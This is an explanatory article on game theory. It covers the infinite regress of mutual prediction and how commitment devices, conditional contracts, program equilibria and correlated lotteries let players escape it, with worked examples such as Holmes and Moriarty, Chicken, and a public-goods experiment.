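# Commitment and correlated choice as ways out of the infinite regress of mutual modelling

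## Why reasoning about each other has no natural end

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Anyone facing such a decision has good reason to predict the others' choices. But if the others are predicting too, a sound prediction has to cover their predictions, including those about the first person, and so on without end. Economists have known about this infinite regress of mutual modelling since the 1920s. Game theorists often deal with it by studying which combinations of choices fit together, setting aside how the players would reason their way to them. Other approaches rely on one player's choice depending on the other's, through a binding commitment, through a contract or program that reads its counterpart, or because both players reason in the same way. The players then do not need to follow the chain of predictions, and they can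 sometimes achieve results that would be impossible if they chose independently.

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, that are all best replies to each other, so no player gains by changing only their own.

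In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Textbooks label the four payoffs T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Defecting gives a player 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Defection is therefore the best reply to either choice, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

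In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to give way, and both lose most if neither does. The best reply is to do the opposite of what the other driver does, so each driver has to predict the other's choice. A player in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't need to, because the best reply is the same whatever the other player does. Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver gives way and the other drives on, and a third in which both choose at random with the right odds.

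A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to, if the player makes the best possible reply. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, because a player whose opponent is sure to defect can defect too. In Chicken it is the payoff from giving way to a driver who will not. A player who can secure this much against hostile opponents has no reason to agree to anything that yields less.

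### Holmes and Moriarty

The economist Oskar Morgenstern found the regress in a detective story. In Arthur Conan Doyle's "The Final Problem", Sherlock Holmes flees Professor Moriarty on a train from London towards Dover and the Continent. Holmes sees Moriarty on the platform as the train pulls out and expects him to hire a faster special train. So Holmes gets out at Canterbury, the one stop on the way, and Moriarty goes past to Dover. Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had been even cleverer. Moriarty would have foreseen this and stopped at Canterbury. Holmes would then have had to foresee that and stay on to Dover, and Moriarty would have had to foresee that too.

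Sakai (2021), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and Theory of Games*, traces the example through Morgenstern's career. Morgenstern first used it in his 1928 book on economic forecasting, and again in a 1935 article against the assumption of perfect foresight. Theories of general equilibrium, which describe how all the markets in an economy balance at once, relied on that assumption. Morgenstern argued that it led to paradox as soon as people had to predict one another's actions. A colleague then pointed him to a 1928 paper on parlour games by the mathematician John von Neumann. The two talked at Princeton in 1939, began writing together, and published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944.

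The book models the chase as a game. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, reproduces Moriarty's payoffs, which Holmes wants to minimize.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty stops at Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gains 100 if he catches Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes reaches the Continent. If Holmes is alone at Canterbury, he is alive but still in England, which counts as a draw. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one man would always want to change his. But von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every two-player game of pure opposition has optimal strategies if the players may randomise.

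Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability *p*. Moriarty can expect 100*p* by going to Dover and −50*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 − 150*p*, by stopping at Canterbury. The two are equal when *p* is 0.4, and Moriarty then expects 40. If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability *q*, he expects 150*q* − 50 when Holmes goes there too and 100 − 100*q* when Holmes gets out at Canterbury. These are equal when *q* is 0.6, and the value is again 40. With these probabilities, the two men end up at the same station 48% of the time, Holmes escapes to the Continent 16% of the time, and the remaining 36% are draws.

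Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that Holmes is therefore "as good as" 48% dead when his train leaves London. Carter objects that this confuses a chance with a result, because Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and says he should insist on playing the game out. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also noted that Doyle had given each man his more probable course, Canterbury for Holmes and Dover for Moriarty.

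Randomising ends the regress because Holmes's plan no longer has to be secret. Moriarty could learn the 0.4 probability and gain nothing by it. A fair coin would not work as well. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* calculates that if both men tossed one, Holmes would die half the time, which is only slightly worse than 48%. The bigger problem is that if Moriarty knew about the coin, he would go to Dover and expect a payoff of 50 instead of 40.

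This depends on the two men wanting exactly opposite things. Holmes can work out odds that protect him whatever Moriarty thinks, so he doesn't need a model of Moriarty. Safe strategies are less useful in other games. In the prisoner's dilemma the safe strategy is to defect, which secures a payoff of 1 but gives up any chance of 3. In Chicken the safe strategy is to give way, but a driver who expects the other to give way should drive on. The other driver can work that out too, so the regress returns.

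### Players as machines

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, put the problem in terms of computation. As Cubitt and Sugden (2014) describe his model in *Common reasoning in games*, each player is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, that tries to choose rationally by simulating the reasoning of the other machines. The first machine simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither ever chooses. Binmore concluded that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal".

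No program can always find the best reply, even by a method other than simulation, and the train chase can be used to show why. Suppose Moriarty has a program that reads Holmes's program and always stops with the right station. Holmes's programmer can then write one that runs Moriarty's program on the text of Holmes's program, waits for the answer, and goes to the other station, which makes the answer wrong. Alan Turing used this kind of argument, called a diagonal argument, to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. More speed or memory would not help Moriarty, because any program he uses will either give a wrong answer or run for ever against some opponent.

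Still, the conclusion is narrower than Binmore's phrase suggests, because whether a perfectly rational machine exists depends on the game, including how its rules treat a player that never finishes computing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-line program that defects makes the best reply to any action without simulating the other player. In a game where both players only want to match, two simulators will run forever, but they will still match if the rules give every player that never finishes the same default action.

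The regress enters the prisoner's dilemma once a player wants to cooperate only if the other cooperates. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers the obvious program for this, which simulates the opponent and then does the same thing. Two such programs simulate each other without end, unless their author builds in some way to stop. The rule also doesn't determine what the players do. If each cooperates exactly when the other does, they could both cooperate or both defect.

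### Stopping at a fixed depth

People do stop somewhere, and the usual test of where is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022) traces the first such experiment, and the level-k model that grew out of it, to Rosemarie Nagel in 1995. In that model, a level-0 player does not reason about the others. A player at any higher level believes that everyone else is exactly one level lower and makes the best reply.

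If level-0 players average 50, level 1 chooses about 33, level 2 about 22 and level 3 about 15. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) gives the general formula as the level-0 average multiplied by two thirds once for each level. The choices shrink towards 0, the game's only Nash equilibrium. According to *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* (2024), however, the choices of Nagel's subjects clustered around one or two steps of reasoning.

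What players say to their teammates is consistent with this. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) gives the example of a level-1 player who expects everyone to pick 50 to 55 and proposes about 35. A level-2 player realises that the others are calculating too, expects them to start from 60 and play 40, and so proposes two thirds of 40.

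In a variant called the cognitive hierarchy model, a player believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels. *On the Effect of Bounded Rationality in Mixed Duopoly Markets* cites an application to the Texas electricity market, where this model explained behaviour better than Nash equilibrium did.

Evidence supports level-k reasoning as a description of how people think, but the model is much weaker as advice on how to reason. If two level-2 players meet, each takes the other for a level-1 player, and both are wrong. The model also gives a player no reason to stop at two steps, apart from the effort of taking a third.

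More steps of reasoning do not always bring players closer to an equilibrium. In the train chase, a naive Holmes heads for Dover, so a Moriarty who thinks one step goes there too. Holmes at two steps gets out at Canterbury, Moriarty at three stops there as well, and Holmes at four goes back to Dover. This cycle repeats forever. Against a Moriarty who thinks one step, Holmes survives if he thinks two steps but dies if he thinks four. In the prisoner's dilemma, further steps change nothing, because every player who thinks at least one step defects.

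### Looking for a fixed point

The other way to stop is to find a fixed point, where one more step of reasoning would change nothing. A Nash equilibrium is such a point because each player predicts the others correctly and replies as well as possible. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, applied this idea to programs that reason about one another. They wanted agents that meet other agents as ordinary parts of their surroundings, without being given a list of players in advance. Ordinary programs cannot do this, because of the diagonal argument that defeated Moriarty. So Fallenstein and colleagues added an oracle, an imaginary device that a program can ask about the outputs of other programs, including programs that use the same oracle.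 A typical question is whether some program outputs 1 with a probability above a given threshold. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability exactly equals the threshold, in which case it may answer at random.

That small freedom is enough to prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may randomise. This removes the contradiction, much as Holmes's 0.4 made it pointless to try to outguess him. Fallenstein and colleagues used such oracles to define rational agents that follow causal decision theory, which values an act by what it brings about, and offered the result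 as a foundation for classical game theory.

It is less clear whether anything like this could exist outside mathematics. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) notes that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right answer, though there is no way to tell when they have settled. The paper calls real-world versions "at least distantly plausible", but says the assumption that all players use the same oracle is hard to justify.

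The assumption that the players share an oracle matters a great deal. In Chicken, an oracle on which the first driver drives on and the second gives way is just as consistent as one with the roles reversed. Drivers who relied on different oracles could both drive on, so sharing an oracle comes close to having agreed on an equilibrium beforehand.

The same difficulty affects Nash equilibrium without oracles. Game theorists usually assume that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Cubitt and Sugden point out that Robert Aumann's standard model of common knowledge describes players whose beliefs are already consistent, and leaves out the steps by which they would arrive at those beliefs. They also cite Michael Bacharach, who doubted that players' own reasoning could always justify equilibrium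 play, even in games with only one equilibrium.

Their alternative spells out the steps of the players' common reasoning, which can establish that a rational player may use a given strategy, that a rational player must not, or neither. This improves on Binmore's machines because the reasoning is always consistent and reaches some conclusions, but it does not always pick out a single strategy. In Chicken, each action is the best reply to some action by the other driver, and rationality alone gives neither driver a reason to be the one who yields.

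Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players can learn their way to an equilibrium through repeated play if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some weight to what the opponent will actually do. Nachbar (1996) found that learning to predict an opponent can conflict with replying optimally to that opponent, which is an obstacle to building a general theory on this result. The 2025 paper on limit-computable oracles partly addresses this problem by constructing a class of policies that do contain the grain of truth, and players who use them end up close to an equilibrium. But the construction uses a shared reflective oracle, and learning takes time, which players who meet only once do not have.

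Many games, such as Chicken, also have several equilibria. Theorists have proposed stricter definitions to narrow the choice, with mixed success. Binmore said that, for games in which moves can reveal information, he could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium, each with a serious case for being the right one.

In the prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium, best-reply reasoning leaves both players with 1 when they could have had 3. Better prediction doesn't help, because defecting is still the best reply even when each player foresees the other's defection perfectly. This happens because each player computes a best reply by holding the other's choice fixed and changing only their own. If the two choices always matched, each player would be comparing 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and would cooperate.

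### How one choice can depend on another

The most familiar way to tie choices together is an enforced rule. Two players might each give an agent binding instructions to cooperate only if the other player has signed the same instructions. A court, an escrow service or a machine could enforce them. The players don't need to model each other's reasoning, but they do have to trust that the rule will hold when one of them would prefer to break it.

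The players' choices can also depend on each other because each player, or a program acting for the player, reads the other's decision rule and fits its own action to it. If one side rewrites its rule, the other reads the new version and changes its action. This works only if the rules are readable and the players actually follow them. It can also bring the regress back one level up, since each rule may refer to the other.

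Shared reasoning does not require the players to communicate. Two people who think alike and face the same problem may reach the same answer for the same reasons, much as two calculators give the same result for the same sum. If they are sure enough of this, they can disregard the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects. Decision theorists disagree about whether that gives either player a reason to cooperate. On causal decision theory it does not, because neither choice causes the other. Evidential decision theory values an act by what one should expect given that one does it, and on that view a player's own cooperation is welcome evidence that the other will cooperate too.

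## Fixed and conditional commitments

A player can stop the regress by giving up the freedom to choose. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) asked who backs up when two trucks loaded with dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver backs up if he thinks the other won't, and stays put if he thinks the other will. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, especially what he called a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

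### Committing to one action

Chicken is an example. Its payoffs, shown below, are those of the prisoner's dilemma with the two lowest swapped, so a crash is the worst result for both drivers.

| | Gives way | Drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives way** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Drives on** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If neither driver can commit, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random. Each gives way a third of the time and has an expected payoff of 5/3, and they crash in four games out of nine. Now suppose the row driver locks the steering wheel straight ahead and throws away the key while the column driver watches. The column driver would get 1 by giving way and 0 by crashing, so the column driver gives way and the row driver gets 5. Neither has to predict the other's predictions, because the column driver only needs to see the locked wheel, and the row driver only needs to know that the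 column driver has seen it and would rather not crash.

Schelling's example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer, so he has little reason to believe the buyer's claim that he won't go higher. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At a price of $17,000, he would now gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse, and the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

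The bet works only if the seller knows about it and it is hard to undo. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and the third party would have reason to accept, because he collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. The haggling would then start again. A buyer who bet with many people would be safer, since buying them all off might cost too much.

Negotiators have more practical ways to commit themselves. Union leaders can raise their members' hopes of a $2 wage so high that the leaders would lose their positions if they accepted $1.60. A government can send negotiators bound by a law that the legislature won't meet in time to change. In both cases, the negotiators are stronger because they have no power to concede. Schelling warned that such commitments are hard to establish and that both sides may be unsure how strong the commitments are. He also warned that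 negotiations can end in stalemate if each side commits before hearing from the other.

A fixed commitment doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because the other player's best reply is always to defect. A player who commits to cooperating therefore gets 0, and one who commits to defecting gets 1. A commitment to cooperate only if the other player cooperates could do better, because it gives the other player a reason to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that one-sided conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct than fixed ones, probably because they bind a player to a more complex pattern of behaviour.

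### When the conditions form a circle

Shops make conditional commitments when they promise to match any competitor's price. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) explain in *A commitment folk theorem* that such promises can help shops cooperate to keep prices high, at their customers' expense, because a shop that cuts its price wins few customers from a competitor whose price falls automatically. In some markets with few sellers, these promises make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy, meaning that no other price does better whatever the other sellers do.

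Suppose two shops each offer a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Whatever the first shop charges, the second must charge $50 less, and the first must then charge $100 less than it already does, so no pair of prices fits both promises. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, an earlier draft of the paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, adds that the shops would never finish if they tried to keep their promises by adjusting their prices.

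The prisoner's dilemma has the same problem if players commit to rules about each other's actions. Two players who both promise to match each other could both cooperate or both defect, like two programs that copy each other. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, none of the four outcomes satisfies both promises, because the first requires the two actions to be the same and the second requires them to differ.

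One remedy is to specify what happens in such cases. In *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, Bastianello and Ismail (2021) let each player submit a rule that responds to the others' actions. If an outcome fits all the rules, and everyone likes it at least as much as any other outcome that fits, the players receive it. Otherwise everyone gets 0, the lowest payoff in the model. Two matchers in the prisoner's dilemma then get 3 each, because they both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Neither gains by switching rules. Unconditional defection would lead to mutual defection and a payoff of 1, and mismatching would give 0.

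However, the results depend largely on the penalty for disagreement. Bastianello and Ismail state that with four or more players, any outcome, however bad, can be an equilibrium. The players' rules can be set so that anyone who changes a rule leaves the group with no consistent outcome and gets 0. The model also needs somebody outside the game to impose that penalty.

### Rules arranged in levels

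Nigel Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, reached cooperation by a different route, using his theory of metagames. He wanted to define strategies that respond to the opponent's action, but players who move at the same time can't see each other's actions first. According to Kalai and colleagues, Howard solved this by arranging the players' rules in levels. At the lowest level, a player picks an action. At each higher level, a player picks a rule that responds to the opponent's choice one level down. Each rule responds only to a lower level, so the rules can't form a circle.

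The prisoner's dilemma needs only two levels of rules. At the lower level, the second player has four possible rules for responding to the first player's action: always cooperate, always defect, match and mismatch. At the upper level, the first player picks one of 16 rules for responding to those four. If the second player matches, and the first player cooperates with a matcher and defects against the other three rules, both cooperate and get 3.

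This is an equilibrium. If the second player switched to always defecting, the first player would defect too, and the second player would get 1. Always cooperating or mismatching would get the second player 0, because the first player would defect while the second cooperated. The first player faces a matcher, so it gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

Howard called his solution descriptive, not normative. It identifies cooperation as a stable outcome but is not advice to cooperate. This limit matters because players in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma can't bind themselves to such rules, and each still does better by defecting.

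The number of rules also grows very quickly. If the first player has 16 rules, the second player has 65,536 possible rules for responding to them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this complexity may be why the model found few applications.

### Cooperating with people of the same kind

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) treated commitment as a matter of character. He took up the question, raised by Thomas Hobbes's character the Foole, of whether it is rational to keep a fair agreement when breaking it would bring a greater gain, even if it was rational to make it. Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always acts to get the highest payoff. A constrained maximiser gives up some gains for the sake of a fair outcome. According to MacIntosh's summary of the theory in *Two Gauthiers?*, constrained maximisers do this only with people who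 have a similar disposition. Gauthier argued that they can expect to do better than straightforward maximisers, because others will cooperate with them.

Whether they do depends on how well people can read each other. Suppose that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability *q*. In all other cases, both players defect. With the usual payoffs, a constrained maximiser expects 1 + 2*p* against another constrained maximiser and 1 − *q* against a straightforward one. A straightforward maximiser expects 1 + 4*q* against a constrained maximiser and 1 against another straightforward one. If half the population is constrained, constraint pays better when *p* is more than two and a half times *q*. If only a tenth is constrained, *p* has to be more than six and a half times *q*.

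This calculation takes the population as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, found the same weakness in Gauthier's argument. He improved the original model by allowing for accidental exploitation and examining how readable people would have to be, but still concluded that the argument arguably covers only one person entering a population of simple rule-followers. It doesn't show what people should do if they all choose their dispositions strategically.

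Another objection is that the definition of the disposition is circular. Suppose a constrained maximiser is someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers and with nobody else. To find out whether Ann is one, we need to know whether Bob is, and vice versa. Watching them may not help, because if they are the only two people and they cooperate with each other, the definition is satisfied whether both are constrained maximisers or neither is. The regress also returns if each has to classify the other before acting.

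One reply is to define the disposition by something that people can check separately, such as an oath. Ann then cooperates with everyone who has taken the oath, including Bob, and people can identify the oath-takers without knowing how they treat each other. But some people might take the oath and break it, so the argument now depends on how reliably people keep it.

Another reply keeps the circular rule and adds that people should cooperate whenever mutual cooperation is consistent with it. That works for two matchers but doesn't help when a matcher meets a mismatcher. Howard's levels would also remove the circle, but they would create a serious problem for Gauthier. A rule in that system responds only to rules one level below it, so nobody could use it to recognise people of exactly the same kind.

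Even when a disposition is well defined, it is unclear whether acting on it is rational. If the disposition forces Ann to cooperate, acquiring it may have been rational, but that doesn't make her cooperation a rational choice. If it changes what she wants, she is acting on her new preferences, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma for her.

### Devices that respond to devices

Kalai and colleagues found a simpler way out of the regress. In their model, each player can hand the decision to a commitment device, such as an agent, a contract or a program. The device responds to the other player's device, not to the action that device produces.

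The players start with a table that lists the available devices and gives exactly one pair of actions for every pair of devices, so no two devices can contradict each other or leave the result open. Each player picks a device without seeing the other's choice. The devices carry out the actions in the table, and the players receive the payoffs of the original game. Choosing a device is therefore an ordinary game with a longer list of strategies, and Nash equilibrium has its usual meaning.

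The two shops can use the same method. Each advertisement would contain a posted price and a rule for responding to the other shop's posted price. If both post $500 and promise to go $50 below the other's posted price, both sell at $450, and neither has to respond to the other's $450. The newspaper would need to reject any advertisement that doesn't give a definite price against every other.

Commitment in this model is voluntary. For each action in the original game, a player has a neutral device that plays it. The other player's device must respond the same way to all neutral devices, so a player who declines to commit can keep the choice of action private.

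Kalai and colleagues illustrate the model with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma. The spouses can act for themselves or hire a tough or flexible lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types. With the usual payoffs, the table looks like this.

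| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperates | No lawyer, defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperates** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **No lawyer, defects** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and it is better than all of them if the other spouse has hired one too. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium, and each gets 3. A spouse who abandoned mutual cooperation would get 5 in the original game but gets only 1 here, because switching lawyers also changes what the other spouse's lawyer does.

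The flexible lawyer exploits a spouse who cooperates without a lawyer, because the lawyer cannot distinguish that spouse from one who means to defect. If flexible lawyers cooperated with everyone who came without a lawyer, people would come without one and defect.

The devices make cooperation stable, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. If both spouses have tough lawyers, neither gains by being the only one to switch.

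The definition of a flexible lawyer avoids the circularity in the definition of a constrained maximiser. "Flexible" is a label in a table that both spouses know in advance, so nobody has to work out how the lawyers behave to decide which of them are flexible. However, the spouses have to trust that lawyers can identify each other correctly and that every lawyer with the label behaves as the table says.

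### Reaching any reasonable payoff

Kalai and colleagues proved a theorem about how much such devices can achieve in any two-player game with finitely many actions. A payoff pair is feasible if some lottery over the game's outcomes gives it on average. The theorem states that, for each game, a single set of voluntary devices is enough to support every feasible pair that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs. Each such pair is the result of some Nash equilibrium in the choice of devices.

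Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after a similar result for repeated games, where players can support the same payoffs by punishing anyone who stops cooperating. Commitment devices let players support those payoffs in a single round.

The game of fight-or-relinquish shows why the proof needs more than a flexible lawyer.

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

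Each player does better by fighting than by relinquishing, whatever the other does, so without commitment both fight and get 2. This is also each player's minimax payoff. No cell gives both players more than 2, but a fair lottery between the two cells where one player gets 10 gives each an average of 5. The players could take turns in a repeated game, but in a single round they need a way to draw lots.

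To reach 5, the players have to coordinate their actions. If they randomised separately, sometimes both would fight and sometimes both would relinquish. If each fights with probability *f*, each expects 2*f*² + 10*f*(1 − *f*), which is at most 3⅛, when *f* is ⅝.

A device in the proof has three parts: a proposed lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players propose the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the part after the decimal point to determine the lottery's outcome. If the proposals differ, or if either player leaves the proposal blank, both devices play their fallback actions.

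To get 5 each on average, both players propose that the first player fights and the second relinquishes if the fractional part of the sum of their numbers is below one half, and that they swap roles otherwise. If the first player enters 0.7 and the second enters 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and its fractional part is 0.3, so the first player fights and gets 10 while the second relinquishes and gets 0.

Neither player can rig the draw. If the second player picks a number at random, with every value equally likely, the fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the first player enters. A random spin makes a wheel's starting position irrelevant in the same way. The same is true with the players' roles reversed. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery, and it needs no referee to draw the number.

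The players also have no reason to refuse the lottery. Both choose fighting as their fallback, so a player who proposes something else gets at most 2 instead of an average of 5. The loser of the draw would rather fight and get 2 instead of 0, but the device already controls the decision, so the loser relinquishes.

The argument extends to other games if each player chooses a fallback that holds the other to the minimax payoff, randomising if necessary. Neither player can then gain by deviating from a lottery that gives both at least their minimax payoffs on average. No equilibrium can give a player less, because a player can always decline to commit, randomise over the neutral devices and secure the minimax payoff. In fight-or-relinquish, the payoffs that devices can support form a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (2, 8) and (8, 2). Correlated equilibrium, in which players receive private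 recommendations that they are free to ignore, allows only (2, 2), because nobody would follow a recommendation to relinquish.

Some punishments work only if the other player can't predict them. In a variant of the game, each fighter also chooses between two styles. One player, the trend setter, gets 3 if the styles differ and 1 if they match, and the other, the copier, gets 3 if they match and 1 if they differ. Each can hold the other to an average of 2 by choosing a style at random. But if the other's device could read which style had come up, it could pick the best response and get 3. The devices in the proof ignore each other's fallback actions because full transparency would weaken the threat that sustains the agreement.

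The full theorem generally needs infinitely many devices, because there are infinitely many possible lotteries. Kalai and colleagues show that a finite number is enough if the players use only lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of, say, one hundredth.

Two people could carry out a simple version on paper. Suppose they have to decide who gets an item they can't divide. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the one who yields gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0. Each signs the same contract and seals the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. Under the contract, the first person gets the item if the numbers match, and the second gets it if they don't. Anyone who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an expected payoff of 2.5, whatever number the other person writes.

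They could do without the envelopes. Each person would publish a large number made by multiplying either two or three primes, and the contract would depend on whether both had used the same number of primes. Under the usual assumptions of cryptography, nobody else could tell how many primes a person had used until that person revealed them.

Devices can also carry information. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure buried in one of three places with equal probability. Two players live at two of the places, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own place. They have to meet at the treasure to dig it up, but they can't talk. Without devices, they can find it at most two times out of three.

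Now suppose each player has a stubborn device, which stays at home, and a flexible one, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if both are flexible. Each player picks the stubborn device if there is treasure at their home and the flexible one otherwise, so they always meet in the right place.

These results show what commitment devices could do if they existed. Kalai and colleagues present them as mathematical constructs that may not be natural in real life, and leave open whether the players or some outside body would create them. The players also have to propose exactly the same lottery out of a great many, which is hard to imagine unless they talk first. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that requiring players to reveal their commitment strategies or their models' source code may be impractical.

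It is less clear how much hidden devices can achieve. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1985 argument by Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro that secretly appointing an agent can't really change the equilibrium of a game. They also cite Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai, who argued in 1993 that doing so can change the payoffs drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

### A laboratory test

In *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (2015), Andreas Reischmann tested whether people make good use of conditional commitments when a computer enforces them. He put 195 subjects, mainly students at Heidelberg University, into groups of five that stayed together for 20 periods. In each period, every subject received 10 points and either kept them all or put them all into a group project. Each contribution gave 6 points to every member of the group, including the contributor. A subject who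 contributed therefore lost a net 4 points but gave the other four members a total of 24, which makes the game a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

In 19 of the groups, the subjects chose whether to contribute. In the other 20, each subject stated how many of the others would have to contribute first. A subject could enter 0 to contribute regardless of the others, 1 to 4 to set a condition, or 5 to not contribute at all. The computer then selected the largest number of contributors that satisfied everyone's conditions.

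This last rule deals with the ambiguity between two matchers. If all five subjects require four others to contribute, their conditions allow either everyone or no one to contribute. The computer chooses everyone, and each subject gets 30 points. If one subject tries to free-ride by entering 5, the others' conditions can't be met, so nobody contributes and that subject gets 10 points.

In some groups, subjects knew that every member would benefit equally from the project. In the others, each subject had a 20% chance of gaining nothing from it, and knew only whether they themselves would benefit. The table shows average contribution rates over the last ten periods. The rates for the second kind of group include only subjects who stood to benefit.

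| | Conditional contributions | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone's benefits known** | 93% | 60% |
| **Only own benefits known** | 81% | 53% |

If the two methods had been equally effective, differences this large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time. When everyone's benefits were known, the two methods gave similar results in the early periods, but contributions then fell under the simple choice and rose under the conditional one. When subjects knew only their own benefits, contributions under the conditional method dropped sharply at the very end, which Reischmann attributes partly to mistakes and partly to groups that hadn't yet settled down.

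Nash equilibrium does little to explain these results, because it allows any number of contributors except one. Reischmann instead predicted that groups would settle on outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. When everyone benefits from the project, that means four or five contributors. Four contributors fit the prediction because the fifth subject, who gets 34 points while the others get 24, would lose by contributing. None of the four can gain by withdrawing as well, because their conditions can require all four to contribute, and they would all get 10 if one withdrew.

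Fourteen of the 20 groups with conditional contributions settled on an outcome, and in all 14 it was of the kind the theory predicted. The prediction assumes that, in the long run, people choose messages that neither make them immediately worse off nor leave them open to exploitation. Only about half of the messages met both conditions, so the theory predicted the groups' final outcomes better than the messages they chose along the way.

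Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, also report significantly higher contributions with the conditional method. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2022), in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, then let subjects choose how much to give and make their offers depend on the group's total. With complete information, the conditional method again raised contributions, and almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto efficient, meaning no one could gain without someone else losing. With incomplete information, simple voluntary contributions did as well as the conditional method.

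## Contracts and programs that recognise each other's text

The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues depend on a table that fixes in advance what each device does against every other. People who write their own contracts have no such table. If Ann's contract depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on Ann's, neither person can work out what their own contract requires without first working out what the other's requires, so the regress moves from the players to their contracts.

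Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, give an example from tax law. Pennsylvania doesn't tax people who work there but live in another state, provided that state has a reciprocal agreement with Pennsylvania. Suppose two states are in a prisoner's dilemma in which exempting the other's residents means cooperating. If the second state exempted everyone unconditionally, the first would have no reason to exempt the second's residents. Each state therefore needs a conditional law. Written out in full, each law would exempt any state that exempts any state that exempts any state, and so on for ever.

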